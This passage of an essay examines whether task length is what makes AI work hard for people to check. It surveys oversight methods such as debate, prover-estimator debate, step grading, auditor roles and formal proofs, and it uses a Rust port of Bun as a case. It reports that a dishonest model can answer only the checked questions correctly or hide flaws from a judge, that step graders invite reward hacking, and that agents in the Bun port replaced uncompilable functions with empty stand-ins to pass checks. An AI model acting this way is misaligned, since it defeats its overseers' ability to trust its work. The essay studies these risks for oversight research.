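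Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, build a theory on this difference. They consider a model whose long computation relies on many answers from a source such as human judgement. They call the computation robust if its result stays the same when at most a small share of those answers are wrong. With their method for robust computations, the number of answers a person must check depends on that share and not on the computation's length. In the earlier calculation, ruling out an error rate above 1% took about 300 checks that found no errors, but ruling out one above 10% takes only 29.

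The method also has to work when the model lies. A dishonest model could wait to see which answers the person wants to check, then make only those correct. Some versions therefore make the model commit to its answers first by sending a checksum, a short value calculated from all of them. Since a correct answer to the wrong question is no use, the model must also prove that it asked the right questions.

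None of this helps when the result depends on every answer. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no method of this kind works for all computations, because in some the person would have to check every answer. They suggest making work robust where possible, for example by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. In the household analysis, that would correct occasional slips, but not step 12 if most of the people asked also thought dropping incomplete records was normal.

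They also found that a single check is enough without robustness when the answers all come from a low-degree polynomial, a simple type of formula. For example, two different straight lines cross at most once, so someone who claims the wrong line will be wrong at almost every point, and one random check will probably expose them. Researchers can convert a database into this form, but no known formula of this kind describes human judgement.

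### Summaries of summaries

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 to summarise whole novels using judgements from people who had not read them. GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, so a program cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarised each passage, then combined the summaries in groups of 10 to 13. It repeated the combining step, usually twice more, until it had one summary of the book.

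At each level, people compared two summaries of the same text and chose the better one. They judged a summary only against the text the model had been given, even if that text was itself a summary with mistakes. Without this division of the work, someone would have had to read the whole book, making each judgement more than 50 times as expensive.

To test the result, the researchers chose 40 popular books from 2020 and had two people read each one in full. The readers wrote their own summaries and rated the models' summaries from 1 to 7. For the best model, over 5% of summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5, but the average was well below that of the human summaries. Whole-book summaries also scored much lower than the summaries at each stage because errors accumulated from one stage to the next, so someone who had seen only the ratings of the pieces would have overestimated the quality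 of the whole.

Some of the errors came from missing context. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand, and the model reported a marriage proposal, though the rest of the chapter makes clear that he wanted to dance. Wu and colleagues gave the model its summaries of earlier passages to reduce such mistakes, but these can't show that a clue in a mystery novel will matter later. They also worried about themes that build up through many small details, such as growing resentment, because each detail may be too minor for any chapter's summary. A reviewer could therefore approve every chapter summary and still miss the theme.

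A model trained only on the opening section of each book, along with one combined summary, did about as well on whole books as models trained at every level of the summary tree. The tree also made errors easier to trace, since a reader who doubted a claim could follow it back to the original passage. A user could check the 40-hour analysis in a similar way if each claim in the report pointed to the steps behind it.

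Today's models can read a whole novel at once, but a person who has to judge the summary without reading the book still needs the text split into short pieces.

### Grading each step

In 2023, Lightman and colleagues applied step-by-step checking to maths. People supplied about 800,000 labels for steps in solutions written by models. The researchers used these labels to train a process reward model, which scores each step instead of only the final answer. Training on steps worked significantly better than training on final answers. The resulting system solved 78% of a representative set of problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems.

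Labelling steps by hand is slow and, in fields like maths, requires experts. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes an automated method that became popular. A model finishes the solution many times from a given step, and the step's score is the share of attempts that reach the right answer. If 12 of 16 attempts succeed from step 5 but only 2 of 16 from step 6, step 6 probably contains a mistake.

This method is hard to use on long work. Scoring the first 79 steps of the 40-hour analysis with 16 attempts each would require about 50,000 further steps, as many as in 632 complete analyses. Doubling the task's length would roughly quadruple the work. Worse, someone would have to judge more than 1,200 finished reports to learn which attempts succeeded. The method scores steps by checking final outcomes, so it is useful only when outcomes are easy to check.

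*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) observes that an agent's individual actions, unlike steps in maths, are not clearly right or wrong, so their correctness has to be estimated from what eventually happens. Step graders are also open to reward hacking, which *VeriGate* (2026) gives as a reason not to rely on them as the main reward. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) reported that existing graders typically failed on maths problems harder than those in the standard collections. According to *PRO-Step* (2026), research on step grading was still concentrated on formal reasoning in September 2026, because logic can settle whether a step there is correct.

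*VersaPRM* (2025) extended step grading to other subjects. Under its labelling rules, a step counts as good only if someone can verify it with common knowledge, a simple calculation or a quick reference. A step that would take a lot of effort to check counts as bad. This could encourage a model to write reasoning that people can follow, but it also penalises correct steps that take a day's reading to confirm, and long research projects probably contain many of those.

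*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* replaces the learned grader with fixed rules. Each operation declares the types of its input and output, and a program checks that they match the declaration. This reliably checks some of the joins between steps. In the household analysis, a rule could confirm that step 12 returns a table with the right columns. But a table missing the poorer families would have the same columns, so the rule would catch the omission only if someone had thought to include the number of rows.

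### Auditing an agent's subtasks

An agent's work can also be checked in pieces while the agent is still doing it. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divides each long task among three roles. A manager chooses the next subtask and writes down what would count as completing it. An executor does the subtask, starting with a fresh record. An auditor then inspects the files or the screen to see what changed, and the manager marks a requirement as complete only if the audit supports it.

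The auditor can look but not edit, and it sees only a short report from the executor, not its reasoning. This makes a confident explanation less likely to influence the verdict. With this system, Qwen 3.7-Plus had a pass rate of 80.7% on the benchmark WeaveBench, compared with 51.8% without it. The gain on Terminal-Bench 2.1 was smaller, with the rate reaching 77.2% instead of 69.7%. On the much harder OSWorld 2.0, the model still passed only 8.3% of the time, up from 2.8%.

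As with the system that Shen and colleagues built, early checking may not explain all of the improvement. An audit of each subtask is also limited by the list of things to look for, and the three roles normally used the same model. If that model treats dropping incomplete records as normal, the manager may not write a requirement about them and the auditor may not object.

### Debating a single step

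Debate instead uses a second model to look for the piece a person should check. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of counting prime numbers. Suppose one debater, Alice, claims that there are 78,499 primes below a million, when there are 78,498. The other debater, Bob, asks her for the count in each half of the range. If her two figures add up to her total, at least one of them must be wrong. Bob picks a wrong one, Alice divides that half in two, and they continue. After 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

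The same method can find a false step in a long calculation, as long as the debaters can state exactly what the result should be at the halfway point. An 80-step calculation takes seven rounds and a million-step one takes 20, but the judge checks one step either way. Irving and colleagues argue that most long arguments are long because they have many branches, and a debate needs to follow only one.

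"AI Safety via Debate" proves that, with perfect debaters, a judge who can make only quick checks could settle a very wide range of problems, including who wins a game of Go with a limited number of turns. The paper also reports a small experiment with images of handwritten digits, in which the judge was a program that saw only a few pixels. With six pixels, the judge alone was right 59.4% of the time. When two debaters chose which pixels to reveal, its accuracy rose to 88.9%.

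In the original theory, an honest debater might need an impossible amount of computing power to defend the truth. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed this requirement for a large class of problems. In its version of debate, the honest debater needs only a realistic amount of computing power, even if the opponent's is unlimited. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the work is.

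One of their examples is a legal contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions. A random sample of sentences would almost certainly miss the comma, but a debater who had found it could point to it. Debate is therefore useful for work in which spot checks are likely to miss a serious error.

But it requires the model to write out an argument so complete that people could verify all of it if they had the time. A related paper, *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), measures how much of the debate the judge has to look at. For the problems it covers, that amount grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size, so doubling the size adds a small fixed amount.

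For the 40-hour analysis, an opposing model could read all 80 steps and direct the user to the faulty line in step 12. It could also supply the missing context that poorer families often left the income question blank, and show the user where this appears in the survey's documentation. The user could then check both the line and the context in a few minutes.

This works only if the opposing model detects the problem and has an incentive to report it. Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which they say experiments must test in each setting. Chen and colleagues doubt that two models will be equally capable and that one of them will be truthful. If neither model detects an error in step 12, they won't debate it. In the design by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, people judge debates only during training. Once the system is in use, the user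 trusts an answer unless the opposing model objects.

### When nobody can find the flaw

A dishonest debater can also divide a question in a way that hides the error from everyone. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* explains it with another example about primes. Computers can quickly show that a 600-digit number is not prime without finding its factors, but finding them can be so hard that some widely used encryption relies on nobody being able to do it.

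Suppose Alice claims that such a number is prime. She divides the smaller numbers into ten ranges and says of each one that it contains no factor. Bob has run the quick test, so he knows that at least one of these statements is false, but he can't tell which. If he guesses wrong, Alice's next statements will all be true and he will lose. If he guesses right, she can divide that range and make him guess again. Bob will almost certainly lose the debate even though he knows Alice is lying.

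The objection's first condition is not met here, because the pieces are harder to judge than the whole. The problem also arose naturally in earlier experiments, so it is not just theoretical. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' version of debate avoids the problem by having the model write out everything, but this gives up the advantage of looking at only a small part of the argument.

Prover-estimator debate is designed to keep that advantage. Alice still divides the question into statements, but Bob no longer has to find the flaw and instead estimates the probability that each statement is true. Alice must then choose a statement and say whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. If one of ten statements is false and neither debater knows which, Bob can give each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, so Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she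 hides the flaw again in the next round, his estimate will be off by about one point. Alice's reward depends on the size of his error, so she gains very little by hiding the flaw.

The disadvantage is that Bob can also express doubt about honest arguments. To win, Alice needs what the researchers call a stable argument, one that survives small doubts about its parts. For example, if two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, the majority remains even if up to a sixth of all the studies turn out to be badly flawed. But suppose an argument has 80 steps that must all be right. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong, and no two are ever wrong together, the conclusion is wrong 80% of the time.

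The protocol rejects arguments that are too sensitive in this way, even when they are correct, because it can't distinguish them from false ones. This makes it safe but less useful. But Alice needs to find only one stable way to make her case. In the household analysis, she could repeat the work with estimates in place of the missing incomes, then compare both results with official statistics. If the results agreed, the conclusion would no longer depend entirely on step 12. If they didn't, the user would learn about the problem.

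The method also limits how finely Alice can divide a question in each round. The computing power Bob needs includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of statements. That factor is 64 for two statements and over a billion for ten. The guarantees are mathematical results about idealised debaters. An early version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, an error corrected in the July 2026 revision. The paper fairly describes the method as mitigating the obfuscated arguments problem, since the method protects the judge from hidden flaws but also rejects some good arguments.

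### A proof too long for its referees

Mathematics provides the best example of people checking a very long argument completely. In 1611, Johannes Kepler claimed that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more space than the way grocers stack oranges, which fills about 74%. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, completed with help from his student Samuel Ferguson. The proof had about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computer programs and data. A journal gave it to twelve referees, who reported after years of work that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not certify all of the computer calculations.

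The referees were experts who could share the work, but they still couldn't finish checking the proof. Hales then started a project to rewrite it in a form that a computer could check in full. His team finished in 2014, using programs called proof assistants, which accept a line only if it follows from earlier lines by one of a small number of fixed rules.

A formal proof meets all the conditions of the objection. The program can judge each line without understanding the whole proof. The connections between lines are exact because each line states which earlier results it uses. One error can't mask another, because the program checks every line, rather than a sample, and rejects any that doesn't follow. For work that people can put into this form, premise 1 is false in the sense that matters, since checking a longer proof mainly takes more computing time.

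Writing a proof in a form that a computer can check used to be extremely slow. The Kepler project took more than a decade, several times as long as the referees had spent on Hales's proof. AI may be changing this. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many of them with proofs in Lean, a widely used proof assistant. OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors, so readers have to check those themselves, as Hales's referees did.

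Even with a formal proof, someone must check that the formal statement matches what the mathematicians meant. If the Kepler project had defined an arrangement of spheres so strictly that no arrangement qualified, the computer could have accepted a correct proof of a meaningless theorem. People have to read the statement and its definitions to rule this out. This takes expertise, but the statement and definitions are usually far shorter than the proof.

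For the household analysis, a programmer could in principle prove that the code correctly calculates the average income of families with complete records. The report would still be wrong if the user wanted the average for all families. Someone who knows the survey could notice the difference in a minute by comparing the description of what the code calculates with the description of what the user wanted.

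## Whether length or something else marks the divide

A computer can check a formal proof of any length, yet a statistician can read the one faulty line in the household analysis and still approve it. Both cases are consistent with length being one of several influences, but the argument from length is that length is the main thing separating work that people can check from work they can't.

Work may be easy to check for at least four reasons other than its length: people agree on what success looks like, the result arrives quickly, the checker has the relevant background information, or the checker is an expert. Long tasks often have vaguer goals, later results and more background to learn, so length could predict which work goes unchecked without being the cause.

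Most of the available data are success rates, which show how hard work is for AI models to do. The conclusion is about how hard the same work is for people to check, which is a separate question.

### A length limit for each kind of work

Suppose checking a set of accounts takes six minutes for every hour that went into preparing them, and checking a statistical analysis takes 30 minutes. A user with two hours to spare can then check 20 hours of bookkeeping or four hours of analysis. Length matters in both cases, but the longest task the user can check depends on the kind of work.

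Length would be the main divide if checking got much harder as tasks of the same kind got longer, and if the length beyond which people can't check the work were fairly similar for different kinds of work. If that limit is ten minutes for some work and several years for other work, a user learns more about whether a task can be checked from the kind of work than from its length.

The limits do seem to be very far apart, because it is easy to find examples of every combination of length and checking cost.

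| | Cheap to check | Costly to check |
|---|---|---|
| Short | A sudoku puzzle | A new diet that someone claims is healthy |
| Long | Translating the program Bun into another programming language | The 40-hour household analysis |

If length were the main divide, nearly all work would be either short and easy to check or long and hard to check. Hand-picked examples can show that other combinations exist, but not how common they are. To find that out, researchers would need a random sample of real jobs, with the length of each and the effort needed to check it, and no such sample seems to exist.

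### Work that is easier to check than to do

The sudoku and diet examples come from Wei's 2025 essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, which is about tasks that are much easier to check than to do. Wei also gives the example of a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers many years to program, although anyone can quickly check that it works. That is true of visible features, such as photo uploads, but a visitor can't tell whether the site stores passwords safely.

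Some tasks take about as long to check as to do. Wei's examples are adding two 900-digit numbers and writing some data-processing programs, where following someone else's code takes as long as writing your own. The household analysis is probably close to this. Without a shortcut, every extra hour of analysis adds as much as an hour of checking, so premise 1 holds for this kind of work.

The diet is an extreme case in the other direction. In a few seconds, anyone can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. The difficulty is the wait for results rather than an unclear goal, since researchers can measure health reasonably well.

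People can sometimes prepare a quicker way to check work in advance. A teacher with an answer key can mark a maths problem at a glance, and a programmer with a thorough set of tests can check any number of attempts at the same program. Writing the tests may take a long time, but the programmer only has to do it once.

Wei connects all this to training through what he calls verifier's law, which states that the ease of training an AI to solve a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. A task is most verifiable if:

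- everyone agrees on what a good solution is
- checking a solution takes seconds
- many solutions can go through the check at once
- the check closely tracks the real quality of a solution
- the check can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them

The list includes how quickly the work can be checked but not how long the task takes, so a task that takes a person three years can qualify.

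The evidence for the law is thin. Wei points out that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and models have so far solved them. But he also says that a benchmark without the first four properties is unlikely to become popular, which leaves few hard-to-verify benchmarks for comparison. He doesn't measure verifiability or ease of training either, so "proportional" is a guess. The mechanism is sound, though, because training needs scores that separate good attempts from bad ones. This mechanism also explains why the two questions are easy to confuse. When people can check a kind of work easily, developers can train models on it, and the models get better at it.

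### How Bun's creator checked a million lines of code

In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes how AI agents translated Bun, his program for running and building JavaScript software, from the programming language Zig into Rust over 11 days in May. The original had 535,496 lines of code, and Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew it well would have needed about a year. That is roughly 6,000 hours of work, or 150 times the length of the household analysis.

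The agents added about a million lines. At ten minutes per 100 lines, one person would need ten months to read them. Sumner read a lot of the code next to the original, but he relied mainly on Bun's roughly 60,000 existing tests, which contained over a million individual checks. The tests were written in a third language, TypeScript, so they could test the new version without being translated. Sumner accepted the new code only after every test had passed on six combinations of operating system and processor and he had confirmed that the tests were really running.

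He had other checks too. The Rust compiler rejects many memory errors that Zig allows. Two AI reviewers also examined each change. They saw only the change, not the reasoning behind it, and were told to assume it was wrong. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the translation took about two days. Most of the remaining time went on getting the code to compile and pass its tests.

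The agents sometimes satisfied a check without doing the work. When Sumner asked them to make the code compile, they replaced functions that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins. He then told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem stopped within hours.

By July, Sumner knew of 19 features that the translation had broken without the tests catching it, all since fixed. In one case, the agents had put a necessary step inside a type of check that Rust removes from released software, so the feature worked in development versions but could fail for users. In another, they left a temporary number in the code that cut the limit on stored filenames from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded the lower limit. After the merge, an automated tester ran Bun's parsers 100 billion times on generated input, which led to around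 15 more fixes, some possibly for faults that were already in the original code.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and made the model that did the translation, so he is not a neutral source. Some of his account is easy to confirm. He says Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has used the new version since June, and Willison (2026) found signs of it in his own copy. Wide use makes an obvious failure unlikely, but rare faults could remain. About 4% of the Rust code is also in sections where the compiler can't fully guarantee memory safety.

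The port is strong evidence that a very long task can be checked, at least to the standard that most software meets. But few long tasks come with this much to check the work against. The old program defined the right behaviour, and the team had already written the tests. If Sumner had asked for a new program that would also take three people a year, the work would have been much harder to check, because he would have had no original to compare it with and no finished set of tests.

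### When an agent can check its own work

In the April 2026 Redwood Research essay *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt tried to estimate how much easy checking helps agents. He considers software tasks that are easy and cheap to verify and need no new ideas. He thought a well-directed agent's 50% horizon on these tasks in March was between a month and several years, about 20 times the horizon on METR's tasks. He had expected a factor of four, and he thinks a factor well over 100 is plausible.

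These are informal estimates from Greenblatt's own trials and other people's demonstrations. In two trials, he gave agents software projects that would take people 3 to 30 years of work. The agents seemed to complete 3 to 12 months' worth, though the code was low quality. Greenblatt doesn't say what the projects were, so nobody else can check those figures. He expects horizons at 90% reliability to be much shorter.

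A program could score both METR's tasks and Greenblatt's, so the factor of 20 doesn't measure the difference between work that people can check and work they can't. Greenblatt's explanation is that on his tasks, the agent can also check its own work. It writes tests, runs them, fixes what fails and repeats, so it can usually recover from a bad decision. On many other tasks, a developer can score the result but the agent can't easily tell how it is doing. He thinks performance falls a lot when the agent can't check its own work, and that the further drop when the developer can't check it either is much smaller.

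Even when work is easy to check, agents may not do it well. Greenblatt also gave agents an AI research task that was easy to verify but hard to improve on. They made between a few days' and a little over a week's worth of progress, mainly because they were bad at finding ideas and choosing between them. They also spent a lot of time waiting for experiments to finish.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong, replying to *AIs can now often do massive easy to verify SWE tasks*, argues instead that agents do well on these very long tasks mainly because the tasks are easy to divide and delegate. If so, agents' performance should be less impressive on work that a company couldn't hand to a large team of people who each know little about the whole.

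The Bun port fits both explanations. It had excellent tests and consisted of 1,448 files that up to 64 agents could work on at once. A better comparison would use software that has good tests but is hard to build piece by piece. Greenblatt suggests that programs with complicated algorithms, or with many parts running at the same time, are like this.

### Messy tasks and different fields

In METR's 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues came closer to holding length fixed. They scored their longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether a task was novel, had limited resources or took place in a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks, even after allowing for length. As new models came out, performance improved at similar rates on messy and tidy tasks, and it showed no sign of levelling off on the messier ones.

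This result shows that messiness makes work harder for models, but it does not show that messy work is harder for people to check, because a program scored even the messy tasks. The effect on models could also be larger in ordinary work, since METR could only include tasks tidy enough for a program to grade.

The differences between fields are much larger, such as the 40- to 100-fold gap between software and visual computer use. In its January 2026 note, METR also reported that horizons in maths were similar to those in software, but it put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

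The gaps in model performance between tasks of the same length have little to do with how easy the tasks are to check. A person can often see at a glance whether an agent has filled in a form correctly, and it is even easier to check whether it has made a cup of coffee. So two tasks can take a person the same time to do and be equally easy to check, while one is far harder for a model.

Task length sometimes fails to predict a model's success even within software. METR's note says OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs. Price should be a decent guide to how many hours a job takes, and the METR researcher writes that he still doesn't know why there was no correlation.

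### OpenAI's results by length and by kind

OpenAI's agents succeed on 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% of four-to-eight-hour ones, but their success rates vary much more between kinds of work than between these two lengths. Three of the rates below come from OpenAI. Those for communication, analysis and research infrastructure come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, and the remaining two from a Russian report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

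| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code to run finished models | 25% |

The rates differ by 54 percentage points between the best and worst kinds of work, compared with 11 points between the two lengths. But the two length ranges are adjacent, and the published rates for each kind of work don't control for length. Monitoring a training run, for example, may be a shorter job than writing code to run a model. Some of these categories may also overlap.

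METR's formula, applied to the two length ranges as before, predicts 79% success on tasks of about 20 minutes and 25% on tasks of about 12 hours. If monitoring tasks typically took 20 minutes and coding tasks 12 hours, length alone could explain the whole gap. Twenty minutes seems reasonable for checking on a training run. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the success rate for each kind of work within the two-to-four-hour range.

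The ranking also fits poorly with the idea that models do best at whatever is easiest to check. Agents succeeded more often at communication than at writing code, even though programmers can usually test code and no test can establish that a message is good. Perhaps communication is easier for them, or the tasks are shorter. People may also accept a mediocre message more readily than a program that crashes. TechRadar notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of effort to correct. Reported success rates may be too high for work that is hard to check, which makes comparisons with easily checked work less reliable.

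### Benchmarks and ordinary work

Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, uses the same kind of company data to argue that benchmarks give a misleading picture of real work. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an allowance for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faulty tools. The corresponding estimates on METR's scale are about six hours (41 times as long) for Google and nine hours (33 times as long) for OpenAI.

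Naam infers those longer estimates from a general index of AI capability, not from METR's measurements of the models in question. The inference relies on a past pattern in which every five-point gain on the index doubled the 80% horizon, so an error of five points would change the gap by a factor of two.

Part of the gap also comes from METR timing people who are new to a project. Naam notes that experts may be up to ten times faster, and dividing his ratios by ten leaves a three- to fourfold gap. This is close to Greenblatt's estimate, made seven months earlier, that horizons are two or three times shorter on AI companies' internal tasks than on METR's.

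Naam blames much of the remaining difference on the clear-cut tasks that automatic scoring requires, a weakness METR also acknowledges. Lee adds that in a workplace, goals may change during a project and people may disagree afterwards about whether it went well.

The real disagreement is about how fast models are improving. Kwa and colleagues found that models improved about as fast on messy tasks as on tidy ones, whereas Naam finds that performance on real work is falling further behind METR's trend. Kwa and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier on tasks that a program could score. Naam's data cover only June to October, and OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegated during that time. If they gave better agents harder jobs, the success rate would rise more slowly than the agents' ability. Agents could also be improving more slowly on real work because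 it is harder to train on, as Wei's law would suggest, but these data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

### Context, expertise and slow results

Kwa and colleagues define context as information that experienced employees use but that the task description omits and most outside experts don't know. Missing context seems to hold models back. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* looked at a 2025 OpenAI benchmark in which experts compared people's work with models' work in 44 occupations. Models did well when they had the brief, data and requirements. They appeared to do less well in occupations that depend on long relationships or on working out what a client really wants. Those occupations differ in many other ways, so the pattern is only suggestive.

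Missing context also makes tasks take longer, which is probably why METR's contractors took so much longer than maintainers to fix the same software. A task's measured length therefore partly reflects how much background the person lacked, so length and context are hard to separate as explanations. A reviewer without that background will probably also need longer to check the work.

The evidence on context and expertise, at least, is directly about checking. In the studies of human reviewers, project maintainers and researchers who knew the question found serious faults in work that was short or quick to read. Sumner had a similar advantage with Bun because he created the original program. An equally good programmer new to it would have had the same tests but found it harder to judge whether the agents had translated the code faithfully.

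Slow results are a separate obstacle, and *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes a common argument that this delay makes research taste hard to train. An expert reviewer may forecast the results better but can't remove the delay.

The household analysis could contain two errors that show how these explanations differ. Step 12 drops the families who left the income question blank, and step 47 enters one family's income as 300,000 instead of 30,000. Cutting the task from 40 hours to four, and from 80 steps to eight, would give the user 15 minutes for each step. They would probably catch the extra zero if they compared the entry with the original form, but could still approve the dropped families if they didn't know the survey. If the task stayed at 40 hours and someone told them which families tend to leave the question blank, they would know to look for the missing records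 but could still easily miss the extra zero.
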